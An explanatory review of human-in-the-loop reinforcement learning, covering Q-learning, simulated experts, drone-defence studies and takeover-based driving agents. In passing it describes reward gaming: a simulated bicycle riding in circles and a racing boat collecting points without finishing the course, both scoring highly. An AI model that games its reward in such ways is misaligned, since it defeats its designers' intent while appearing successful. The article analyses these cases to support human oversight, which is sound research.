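# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning and trustworthy human-AI collaboration: what simulated experts show and what deployment needs

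## What human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is, and what it is said to achieve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, also known as interactive reinforcement learning, a person helps train the agent by showing it how to do the task, taking over when it goes wrong, rating its behaviour or talking with it. Advocates expect this to speed up learning and to produce agents that people can work with and rightly rely on. But in many experiments the "person" is another program, the task runs in a simulator, and the experimenters don't measure how people rely on the trained agent. For each result, it therefore matters who taught the agent, who tested it, where, and what the experimenters measured.

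### Learning from reward

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a classic toy case, GridWorld, where the agent stands on one square of a grid and has to reach a goal square. The agent's current square is the state, and its possible moves (up, down, left, right) are the actions. Each move brings a reward, which in the simplest version is −1 for every step and +1 for reaching the goal. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. On a small grid, the policy can be a list with one move per square, while for a car or a robot arm it is usually a neural network.

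A good policy has to look past the next reward, so researchers score a whole sequence of rewards by its discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ the reward for the move after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards more than earlier ones. If γ is 0.9 and every move earns −1 except the last, which earns +1, the direct route from a square three moves away returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09. A five-move detour returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 + 0.66 = −2.78, so the direct route is better.

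The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. For an agent that always takes the direct route, the value of each square is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next square. The square beside the goal has value 1, a square two moves away has −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, and a square three moves away has −1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −1.09.

Many learning algorithms exploit that relation. In Q-learning, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, set out in detail, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after every move it corrects the estimate:

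new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any move from the next square, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the agent reaches the goal, its estimate for that last move rises to 0.5. The estimate for the move before it, which the agent has made once, is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, because the agent had not yet reached the goal when it updated that estimate. When the agent makes that move again, the estimate becomes −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5) = −0.525. Without the goal it would have fallen to −0.75, so the goal now affects the estimate for the earlier move. This effect spreads back roughly one square per visit. The delay matters little on sixteen squares, but Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that basic methods can need millions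 of samples on complex problems. A person who already knows where the goal is could save the agent much of that exploration.

### Four ways for a person to take part

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task. On the grid, the person steers to the goal a few times and the agent learns from the recordings. The person must be able to do the task well with whatever controls the experimenters provide. The recordings give the agent whole sequences of good actions, but no information about squares that a competent person never visits, which is where a half-trained agent tends to end up.

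In intervention-based methods, a person watches the agent act and takes control when it goes wrong, so the corrections cover the situations that the agent's own mistakes produce. According to *BEE* (2026), a robotics paper, these methods differ mainly in when the person takes over and how the resulting data are reused. Some let the operator decide when to take over, while others use an estimate of risk. Either way, someone has to keep watching, and fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely people can train agents this way. Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the "human bottleneck" in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. The corrections are also noisy, perhaps unevenly, since an operator may get the direction of a movement right but its force wrong.

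With evaluative feedback, the person only scores the agent's behaviour or chooses between two pieces of it. Scoring often means clicking "+" or "−", which a layperson can do. The agent learns how good its action was but has to work out what would have been better. Designers often add the score to the reward that the environment already supplies, a technique called reward shaping. Choices between two pieces of behaviour must first be converted into a reward, usually with a mathematical model of noisy human choice. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list problems with live scoring. A score arrives some time after the action it refers to, so the algorithm has to guess which action earned it. People also give less feedback as a session goes on, and some stop once the agent seems to have learned the task.

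In a trial with human trainers, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared people who evaluated the agent's actions with people who advised it which action to take. The advisers were more accurate, gave more advice per episode and kept helping for longer, even though evaluating is the easier task. *CueLearner* (2025) uses a form of feedback between the two, in which the trainer picks from a short menu how an action should change, without having to know the ideal action.

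People usually guide language-model assistants through conversation. They say what they want, answer questions, look at the work and complain. In the terms of the grid, the dialogue so far is the state, the assistant's reply is an action, and the reward is some measure of whether the person got what they came for. Talking requires no special skill, although judging the work may. The agent receives rich but vague information about goals, constraints and tastes that nobody wrote down beforehand. This information is often incomplete until the person sees a first attempt and dislikes it.

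### Programs in the person's place

A simulated expert is a program that stands in for the person during training. When it plays the customer or client of an assistant, researchers usually call it a simulated user. Researchers use simulated experts mainly to save human time. If a task needs a million judgements and each takes ten seconds, a human trainer would spend about 2,800 hours on it, or about seventy working weeks, and would have to start again whenever the researchers changed a setting.

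*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) adds repeatability as a reason to simulate users. Volunteers differ in knowledge, speed and teaching style, and a volunteer who helps twice already knows from the first round how the agent behaves. A simulated user starts each run in the same condition, the experimenter sets its accuracy, and it needs no ethics approval. Safety is another reason in driving or robotics, where an untrained agent will try dangerous actions and a simulated passenger cannot get hurt.

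Simulated experts come in three kinds, the simplest of which is a scripted rule. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used one on a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The script began with the optimal advice for every state, and the experimenters then lowered its accuracy, availability or knowledge to mimic a fallible adviser. The script did give wrong advice, but the experimenters chose how often and in what pattern.

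A trained agent can also do the teaching. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents learned a task alone and then advised other learners. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives a trained program the operator's job of deciding when to take over, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A human remains as a safety backstop.

The newest stand-in for a human user is a language model told to behave like one. It can hold a conversation, which a script can hardly do, but its behaviour is much harder to characterise. In one experiment, *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) kept the assistant the same while four language models each played the user in 90 episodes in a simulated world. The pair finished on time in 28.9% of episodes with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user, but in only 2.2% (two of 90) with Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen user was also by far the wordiest, which may explain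 some of the missed deadlines. Anyone who saw only one of these figures would have attributed it to the assistant alone.

Bignold and colleagues say that simulated users give indicative results and do not replace people. They also point out that a simulated user needs an existing solution to draw on, so it can only be used on problems that somebody has already solved. This limitation does not matter when comparing two algorithms, but it makes it harder to show that human knowledge helps with problems that programs cannot yet handle.

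### Where simulation and reality part

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between results in simulation and results outside it. The more familiar of its two sources is the simulated environment, which has simplified physics and a limited range of situations. Results can fail to carry over even from one simulator to another. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment in which participants programmed a function that identified similar situations for the learning algorithm. These functions sped up learning in simulated soccer, but the same procedure made performance worse in a clone of Super Mario Bros.

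A simulated person that answers instantly, never tires and knows the best action is easier to learn from than most people are. Users simulated by language models make different errors, and one reported fault is that they cooperate too much. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three published sets of quality measures could detect ten faults deliberately added to simulated users, such as a changed goal or an instruction to approve broken work. Each set detected five or six of the faults. Their combined scores were higher for the users that approved broken work than for the unaltered ones. A good score for realism is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user will object when a real one would.

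An experiment can remove one source of the gap and leave the other. A volunteer in a driving simulator is a real person in an artificial environment, while a physical robot that learns from an automatic supervisor operates in a real environment without a human supervising it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

People may not use an agent well even if it learned from real people in a real workplace. Trustworthiness is how far the agent actually does what the people relying on it need. Trust is a person's belief that it will. Reliance is the act of following or overriding the agent, and it is appropriate when the person follows the agent where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong.

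Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing how people use an AI system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), what participants said about their reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

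Suppose an agent advises a person on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right 80 times. The person follows 74 of the 80 right answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Person follows | Person overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 74 (appropriate) | 6 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Agent wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (appropriate) | 20 |

The person accepts wrong advice 12 times (over-reliance) and rejects right advice 6 times (under-reliance). They end with 82 correct decisions, barely more than the 80 they would have had by accepting all the advice. Catching 8 of 20 errors is realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials, and in 37.7% when explanations came with the advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

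Counting how often people follow the agent does not show whether they follow it when it is right. If an agent gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, two people can each follow it 80 times and so have the same rate of agreement, but make different numbers of mistakes. One follows exactly the 80 right answers and makes no mistakes. The other follows four answers in five at random, and so on average accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. This person also rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones on average, which leaves 68 correct decisions.

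The table does not show what the person would have decided alone. Suppose the person writes down an answer before seeing the advice. In the 80 cases where the agent is right, the person's first answer is right in 60 and wrong in 20, and the person accepts the advice in 14 of those 20. In the 20 cases where the agent is wrong, the person's first answer is right in 10, and the person keeps that answer in 8. In the other 10, the person's first answer is also wrong. So in only 2 of the 12 cases of over-reliance did the person give up a correct answer because of the advice.

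*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten used the simple count in the table, ten used measures built on the person's first answer, and two asked whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI, so research on reliance sometimes lacks a real agent, just as research on training agents often lacks a real person. Twenty of the studies recruited novices.

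### The case for the approach, and the four claims inside it

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, makes the broadest case for human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning. He argues that reinforcement learning has always had humans in the loop, because people choose the problem, define the states and actions, write the reward and decide when to deploy. Researchers who ignore this, he says, miss out on help that would speed up learning. Silver and colleagues claim that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Taylor accepts that reward can drive a great deal of behaviour, but replies that a person currently has to supply that reward.

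The argument about context and values is that human input during training can carry knowledge that the reward function omits. A designer writes the reward before training and can only include what they foresee, and the agent then maximises what the designer wrote. Taylor gives the examples of a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a racing boat that got stuck collecting points and never finished the course, both of which earned high reward. Someone watching would have spotted either failure at once, even if they could not have written a rule against it beforehand. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reports a drone-defence experiment with expert advice, likewise refers to "the importance of human context awareness and experience". Xiao and colleagues add the moral argument that an agent cannot bear responsibility for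 what it does, so the people who design and deploy it must.

This is a good argument, but a simulated expert is poorly suited to testing it. A script that computes its advice from the agent's own reward function adds no context or values. It can usefully show that an agent can learn from good advice, but it can't show that people supply what the reward leaves out. A language model acting as the expert is a less clear case, since it may have picked up something of human preferences from its training text.

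The case as a whole bundles together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. The agent learns better with expert input than without it.
2. It still does so when the expert is a real person.
3. The result holds outside the simulator.
4. The people who work with the agent rely on it appropriately.

Testing whether expert input helps at all is fairly easy. Researchers train one agent with the input and one without, give both the same amount of practice, and compare them, ideally in situations new to both. Expert input can help an agent learn faster, reach a higher final score or have fewer accidents during training, and an agent may improve on one of these measures but not the others.

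If a method has been tested only with a simulated teacher, it is unclear whether its benefit will hold with a human one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi give the example of an algorithm that infers the right policy from a trainer's "good" and "bad" verdicts. It outperformed the algorithms it was compared with, but the trainer was a simulated oracle. Krening and Feigh later compared that approach with action advice to see which gave users the better experience, and action advice took less training time and produced better performance. The two studies compared the approach with different alternatives, so the later result does not refute the earlier one, but it does show that success with an oracle is a poor guide to which method suits people.

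Evidence from outside simulation is scarcer. In 2023, Taylor found relatively few successful real-world deployments, counting only tasks where the agent's decisions have real physical or financial consequences. Robotics researchers have since run more trials on physical machines, usually with their own hardware and tasks.

Appropriate reliance does not follow from any of the other three. An agent that improves from 80 right answers in 100 to 95 has become more trustworthy, but a user who has stopped checking will accept all five remaining errors, and one who remembers its old record may keep rejecting good advice. To measure appropriate reliance, experimenters have to record when the agent was right, what the person did, and preferably what the person would have done alone. A user who also teaches the agent needs to be able to tell whether their feedback improved the policy. Otherwise they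 have no sound basis for relying on the agent more or less after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have studied how agents learn from people much more than how people can make this judgment.

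## Airport defence drones trained with simulated experts

Airport defence is a natural case for keeping people involved, because attackers can behave in ways that no designer foresaw and mistakes are dangerous. But one operator can't steer dozens of drones at once. Two overlapping groups of mostly Canada-based researchers have trained simulated drones for the job. Jalal Arabneydi and colleagues used programs as the teachers in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) recruited volunteers in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*. Taylor, who made the broad case for human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, co-authored both papers.

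### Three layers of control

In Arabneydi and colleagues' simulation, defending drones have to keep enemy drones out of a restricted area with a radius of 100 metres. A defender can jam, hack or otherwise disable an enemy that comes within 10 metres. The defenders win if they disable every enemy before time runs out, and they lose as soon as one enters the area.

Three layers control the defenders. At the top, a human supervisor can override the other two. A tactics layer assigns each defender an enemy, and a drone layer flies the defender towards that enemy and disables it. Only the drone layer learns. The researchers gave the tactics layer a fixed rule that assigns each defender the closest enemy.

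The learning layer receives only the assigned enemy's position relative to the drone and outputs a speed and a direction. Because it needs no information about the other drones, the same policy can fly five drones or fifty.

### Mixing the expert's actions with the agent's

During training, the drone sometimes follows its own policy and sometimes explores by trying something else to see what happens. Arabneydi and colleagues let the expert supply some of the exploratory actions. Their rule has two settings, the exploration probability ε (epsilon) and the advice probability φ (phi).

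| What the drone does | Probability | With ε = 0.5 and φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its policy | 1 − ε | 50% |
| Follows its policy with random noise added | ε × (1 − φ) | 40% |
| Follows the expert | ε × φ | 10% |

An advice probability of 0.2 therefore gives the expert 10% of the steps in this example. With the same advice probability, the expert's share falls as ε shrinks during training, reaching 2% when ε is 0.1. The rule is meant to replace some random exploration with informed exploration, and it never overrides the policy on steps where the drone isn't exploring.

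After each step, the training program stores what happened in one of two memory buffers, depending on whether the expert or the agent chose the action. It then learns from samples drawn from both. Arabneydi and colleagues also use "advice probability" for the share of samples that come from the expert's buffer, which can differ greatly from the share of steps the expert flies. For example, if the program draws evenly from the two buffers, an expert who flies 10% of the steps supplies half the samples. The researchers report using advice 10% of the time during learning, which could mean either share.

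### Imitating the expert or pursuing the reward

The agent consists of two neural networks. The critic estimates the return Q from each action, as in Q-learning. The actor is the policy itself, and training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (1/n) × [−β ΣQ(x, g(x)) + (1 − β) Σ‖g(x) − u‖² + λ Σ‖g(x)‖²]

Here x is a situation from the sample, g(x) is the action the actor would take there, u is the recorded action, and n is the number of situations in the sample. The first term pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, the second pulls it towards the recorded action, and the third discourages extreme actions. The weight β (beta) runs from 0 (pure imitation) to 1 (pure self-learning). The printed formula applies Q to the recorded action, which would leave the actor nothing to adjust in the first term, so the researchers presumably ran the standard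 version above.

Suppose an action is a single number, the expert chose 0.4, and the critic's estimate peaks at 0.8 and falls with the square of the distance from it. If λ is zero, the loss is smallest at 0.8β + 0.4(1 − β). Pure self-learning (β = 1) gives 0.8, pure imitation (β = 0) gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0.6. If the critic is right, imitation moves the agent away from the best action. But early in training the critic is often badly wrong. If its estimate peaks at −0.6 when the expert's 0.4 is about right, the even split gives −0.1, which is about half as far off as the agent would be alone.

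In the drone experiment, Arabneydi and colleagues imitated the expert where they had advice and used the critic where they had none, so β effectively switched between 0 and 1. An expert can also add its own reward to the simulator's, which changes what the critic learns to predict.

### Results with 10%, 20% and 100% advice

The researchers trained the agent for 1,000 simulated attacks, repeated the training ten times, and tested saved copies of the agent in a range of configurations. With 10% advice, made up of both actions and rewards, the agent learned faster and won more often than an agent without advice. With 20% advice, it did better still, and the ten runs differed less. With 100% advice, the agent only imitated. It did poorly in the tests, and the outcome depended heavily on the training configurations and the advice.

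Arabneydi and colleagues conclude that advice should be neither too scarce nor too plentiful. They argue that the agent failed at 100% because it had no chance to explore, which is plausible because demonstrations leave out some situations. But we would need to know how often the teacher itself wins in the same tests to tell whether the problem was the imitation or the teacher. Three settings are also too few to locate the best amount of advice, which could be anywhere between 10% and 100%.

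They attribute the smaller spread at 20% to advice steering the learning away from dead ends. But the spread could also have narrowed because all ten agents copied the same teacher, which would make them resemble one another even if the teacher were bad. The success rate rose as well, so the advice was evidently useful, but the narrower spread adds little evidence of that.

Arabneydi and colleagues used two programs as "pseudo-humans" for training, one a hand-written heuristic and the other an agent that had already learned the task. One human expert took part, but only in testing. They describe replacing the programs with a person as future work, although Islam and colleagues had published a paper that does this two years earlier. The results therefore support the claim that an agent learns better with expert input, but they don't show whether the expert can be a person.

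### The overload and the decoys

In the overload scenario, 50 defending drones trained with 20% advice quickly stopped an attack by 100 enemy drones. Programs had given the advice during training, and the defenders flew themselves during the attack, so no human took part. Arabneydi and colleagues nonetheless present the result as showing the importance of human-AI collaboration, because no human operator could have handled so many drones in real time. The scenario does show that a policy that ignores the other drones keeps working when there are many of them, which is useful for designing the drone layer.

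In the decoy scenario, three enemy drones attacked five defenders. The two closest to the restricted area were decoys, and the real threat was behind them. The defending drones failed when they flew alone and succeeded when a human operator helped. This is the only result in the paper where a person made a difference, and the researchers take it as evidence that human awareness of context is valuable.

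The scenario is a fair illustration, but the decoys exploited a hand-written rule, "go for the closest enemy", rather than anything the system had learned. Anyone who knows the rule can design an attack that defeats it. A better rule might have coped without a person. For instance, the simulator grades each enemy's payload from safe to dangerous, and a tactics layer could use that grade. So the scenario shows one person making up for a crude rule in an attack designed to expose it. Showing that people notice what a trained agent misses would require an agent that had learned to choose its targets, and many attacks that the operator had not seen.

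### The same task with volunteers

Islam and colleagues used a simpler attack and focused more on the human side. Five defending drones face a single enemy drone in a two-dimensional simulator, where radar misses the enemy 5% of the time. In the simple version, the enemy follows three fixed waypoints. In the complex version, it passes through one waypoint chosen at random. At each step, a defender can only turn one way or the other. The team earns +1 for stopping the enemy and −1 if it gets into the restricted zone, and each defender gets a small extra reward for getting closer to the enemy.

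The volunteers came from mailing lists for computing science students at the University of Alberta and for industry partners. Thirty people consented, and 11 both flew the drones and finished the survey. About 80% of them had no experience with drone control or defence strategy, though 90% were familiar with AI and games. They steered each drone by clicking on a map to place waypoints.

Each volunteer was meant to do two rounds of 30 to 40 simulated attacks, called episodes. In the first round, volunteers controlled all five drones, which produced ordinary demonstrations. In the second, a trained agent flew the drones and the volunteers corrected it. When a volunteer placed a waypoint for a drone, the agent lost control of that drone until no waypoints were left.

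The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of pilot stopped. The heuristic is a hand-written program that tries to get close to the enemy and cut it off.

| Pilot | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 62% | 64% |
| Heuristic | 60% | 53% |
| Agent trained without demonstrations | about 90% | about 80% |

The heuristic did worse on the complex version and the volunteers did not, which Islam and colleagues attribute partly to practice. The agent beat both, but by then it had flown about 3,500 episodes, roughly a hundred times as many as a volunteer flew in a round, and it didn't have to manage five drones with a mouse. The volunteers were beginners using an unfamiliar interface, and experienced operators might do much better.

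### Learning from recordings in a replay buffer

A replay buffer stores past experiences so that the agent can keep learning from them. Islam and colleagues gave their agent one buffer for its own flights and another for demonstrations, and drew 30% of the sample for each update from the demonstrations. In a batch of 64 experiences, about 19 came from demonstrations and 45 from the agent's own flights.

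If the agent treated demonstrated steps like any others, it would learn what happened after the demonstrator's choice but have no particular reason to make that choice itself. The training method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, adds a penalty that supplies the reason:

penalty = max [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, demonstrated action)

The margin is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for any other, and the maximum is over all the actions. Suppose the demonstrator turned left, and the agent's estimates are 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. The agent already prefers left, but the maximum is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the penalty is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. It reaches zero only when the estimate for left is at least 0.8 above the estimate for right. The usual Q-learning update runs alongside, so reward can still teach the agent to depart from the demonstrations. (Some driving agents learn from takeovers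 without any reward.)

Islam and colleagues used this method to test separately the share of each sample drawn from demonstrations and the total number of demonstrations, either of which could be called the "amount of advice". With 2,500 recordings made by a trained agent, they found no significant difference between drawing 30%, 50% and 70% of each sample from the demonstrations. The agent improved when they increased the number of recordings to 5,000, and again at 10,000. These findings don't contradict the poor result that Arabneydi and colleagues got with 100% advice, since even at 70% the agent was still learning from its own flights. They suggest that the variety of the advice matters more than its share when that share is between 30% and 70%.

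### How much each kind of recording helped

On the simple version, an agent given 2,500 recordings from a trained agent passed 90% success after 1,600 episodes, while an agent without demonstrations took about 3,500. Replacing 500 of those recordings with human ones made no significant difference.

The comparison on the complex version is more informative. In it, Islam and colleagues gave each agent 500 recordings of a single kind. Islam's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment With Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports the averages over five training runs. The learning-curve score summarises performance over all of training, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher.

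| Recordings used in training | Final success rate | Learning-curve score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 0.69 |
| 500 by volunteers | 83.8% | 0.74 |
| 500 by a trained agent | 86.2% | 0.75 |
| 500 by a trained agent with volunteers' corrections | 95.3% | 0.85 |

The thesis reports the same final success rate, 74.18%, for the agent without demonstrations on both the simple and complex versions. One of these figures is probably a copying error, and the text gives different rates for both, about 90% on the simple version and 80% on the complex one. If the true rate on the complex version is nearer 80%, the gain from the volunteers' demonstrations shrinks to about four percentage points.

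The two accounts also differ on whether that gain is real. In the 2023 paper, volunteers' demonstrations significantly beat having none. Islam and colleagues compared methods with a Mann-Whitney test, which counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. Five runs per method give only 25 such pairs, but some of the paper's counts are in the thousands. The researchers must therefore have treated many measurements from the same run as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. For the thesis, Islam redid the tests with one value per run. The volunteers' demonstrations still made learning faster (p = 0.036), but the difference in final success could easily be chance (p = 0.67). The advantage of the corrected recordings over all the others held up on both measures.

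### What the human contribution was

The volunteers' demonstrations did no better than the same number from a trained agent. With five runs each, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in either direction, so it does not prove that the two are equally good. But it gives no sign that people passed on knowledge that the agent lacked. Human demonstrations have a more practical advantage here, because beginners who lose a third of their attacks can produce useful recordings straight away, whereas a trained agent cannot demonstrate the task until someone has solved it.

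Islam and colleagues kept only the winning episodes, so those recordings were not a fair sample of how beginners fly. At a success rate of 64%, the volunteers would need about 780 episodes to produce 500 wins. The filter discarded more than a third of their episodes, compared with perhaps 15% for the trained agent, which won about 85% of the time. Keeping only wins is a sensible way to make good training data, but it also removes most of the bad advice, and bad advice is one of the main reasons to doubt that results with simulated experts carry over to people. In service, the agent would also learn from an operator who takes control and makes things worse, and how much that would hurt is unknown.

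The strongest evidence for a human contribution seems to come from corrections. The resulting agent won 95% of the time, more often than the volunteers or the agent they were correcting. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) had already combined demonstrations with interventions to train landing controllers for unmanned aircraft with less human input. Islam and colleagues add a comparison between corrections and full demonstrations by the same people.

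The comparison is uneven, however, because the corrected flights began with a trained agent at the controls and the demonstrations did not. The agent's skill can't be the whole explanation, since 500 recordings of a trained agent flying alone gave only 86%. Islam and colleagues think the corrected flights helped more because they were more varied. They covered 4,116 more distinct positions than the agent's own flights and 2,761 more than the volunteers'.

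The filter probably contributed to this. When the agent flies alone and only wins are kept, the recordings contain only attacks that it could already beat. When someone steps in and saves a flight that the agent was about to lose, the recordings gain a hard case and a way to handle it. Corrections would then be valuable even if a human didn't make them. The heuristic, or a second agent with different habits, might save other flights and add as much variety. Neither study includes an experiment with a program making the corrections, which would show how much of the 95% depends on human judgement.

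The agent trained on corrections passed 80% in 1,000 episodes. Islam and colleagues say in one place that an agent without demonstrations needs 3,500 episodes to get there and in another that it needs 5,000 or more. But the 1,000 episodes leave out the training of the agent that the volunteers corrected. If that took another 3,500, the total is 4,500, which is little or no improvement. On this evidence, corrections are better regarded as a way to improve a decent agent than as a way to train one in fewer episodes.

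Even so, the study provides some evidence that expert input still helps when the expert is a real person. The evidence is reasonably good for corrections, though it is unclear what the person added, and weaker for full demonstrations.

### Workload, and who was actually on the team

After each round, the volunteers filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is. They used sliders from 1 to 21 to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own sense of success. They rated correcting the agent as easier than flying all five drones. The differences were significant on every item except physical demand, and some were large. When each of the 11 mental demand ratings for correcting is paired with each of the 11 for flying, correcting is rated less demanding in about 93% of the 121 pairs. For time pressure,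 the figure is about 76%.

Correcting a competent agent is probably less work than steering five drones by hand, but the size of the difference is hard to trust because the volunteers always did the correction round second. By then they had already spent 30 to 40 minutes with the interface and the task, so any benefit from practice made corrections look easier. Having half of them start with corrections would have dealt with this.

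The wording of the questions makes the problem worse. Volunteers rate how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", which has no obvious meaning after round one. A volunteer might rate round one 16 for mental demand and find round two equally hard. Answering the second questionnaire literally, they would choose the middle of the slider, 11, and the analysis would record a five-point drop even though they felt no change.

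Islam and colleagues conclude that human-AI collaboration outperforms both people alone and agents alone. Their evidence for the team itself is that volunteers felt more successful in the correction round. The 95% success rate comes from an agent that learned from the corrections and was then tested without supervision. To support the conclusion, one would need to compare the share of attacks that volunteer and agent stopped together with the share that the same agent stopped alone. A team could easily have done worse than its agent if the volunteers, who won 64% of the time by themselves, often took over when they shouldn't have.

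### From the simulator to an operator's desk

Neither study tests whether the results hold outside a simulator. Defence experts advised on the sensors and flight dynamics, but the airspace is flat, and the experiments by Islam and colleagues have only one enemy and perfect communication between the drones. Islam writes in the thesis that getting physical drones to work and communicate together would be much harder than training them in simulation.

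The thesis also did not measure appropriate reliance, although it names over-reliance as a central risk because operators who feel safe may stop paying attention. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) proposes a system that depends even more directly on the operator's judgement. The learned agent ranks the targets, and an operator then approves or changes the list. The agent would therefore make the decision that went wrong in the decoy attack, and an operator who approved whatever was at the top of the list would send the drones after the decoys.

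The set-up of the correction round would have let the researchers test directly whether volunteers trusted the agent too little or too much. Whenever a volunteer took over a drone, the researchers could have restarted the simulation from that moment many times with the agent left in control. If the agent usually lost those replays, the volunteer was right to step in, and if it usually won, the takeover was unnecessary. Attacks that got through while a volunteer was only watching would show where the volunteer had trusted the agent too much.

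## Simulated driving with a person who can take over

Corrections helped the defence drones more than full demonstrations did, but those drones also earned a reward from their simulator. Some researchers train self-driving cars without a reward, because good driving is hard to express as one. A person watches a simulated car and takes over when it drives badly, and the agent learns only from these takeovers. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) cites an analysis in which Knox and colleagues found that many published reward functions for driving failed basic consistency checks.

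In 2022, Li, Peng and Zhou introduced Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which set the pattern for later methods. Peng and colleagues introduced proxy value propagation a year later, and Huang's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison built two more methods, HAIM-DRL and PE-RLHF. The boldest claim is for PE-RLHF, whose agent will supposedly drive at least as well as a standard traffic model even if the person teaches it badly.

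### How a takeover becomes a learning signal

At every step, the agent proposes a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. If the person does nothing, the car carries out the proposal. If the person takes over, the car carries out their action instead, and the program stores both actions for that situation and records which one the person rejected.

In HACO and PE-RLHF, every action has a proxy value, which takes the place of the expected return Q in ordinary Q-learning. After a takeover, training makes this difference as small as possible:

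Q(s, overridden action) − Q(s, corrective action)

The overridden action therefore loses value and the corrective action gains it. (In proxy value propagation, training pulls the two values towards −1 and +1.) But this comparison only covers situations in which somebody took over. To reach other situations, the program uses the Q-learning update without the reward, so the target for an action is the discounted value of what the agent would do next:

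target for Q(s, a) = γ Q(s′, a′)

PE-RLHF adds a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring. (The published formula also halves the current estimate before comparing it with the target. Taken literally, that would make the values grow without limit, so it is probably a misprint.)

Suppose the car is heading for a broken-down lorry. The agent proposes to drive straight on at full throttle, and the person steers left and brakes. All values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. After one update, the value of driving on is −0.5 and the value of steering left and braking is 0.5.

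The update to the previous action, which brought the car to this point, depends on what the agent would do next. If it would still drive on, the target for the previous action is 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, and that action's value moves halfway there, to −0.225. If the agent has already learned to do what the person did, the target is 0.45 and the value rises to 0.225. Approaching the lorry therefore counts as a mistake only if the agent hasn't learned to avoid it.

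### The penalty for needing help

These values come from drives in which the agent and the person share the work. Huang and colleagues warn that the agent may come to depend on being rescued and then drive badly alone. Their remedy, which they take from HACO, is a cost for every takeover that grows with the disagreement between the two actions:

cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the corrective action

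Each action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, for steering and throttle. Suppose the agent drives straight at full throttle, (0, 1), and the person takes over by steering left and braking, (−0.6, −0.8). The cosine between the two actions is −0.8, so the cost, which is one minus the cosine, is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. The program applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover, since that is when the person objected to what the agent was doing.

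The agent learns to predict future costs the same way it learns values, and it subtracts the predicted cost from the value when choosing an action. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted cost of driving on rises from 0 to 0.9. Driving on then scores −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, and the person's action scores 0.5. One step earlier, an agent that would still drive on predicts a cost of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, which lowers that action's score to about −0.63.

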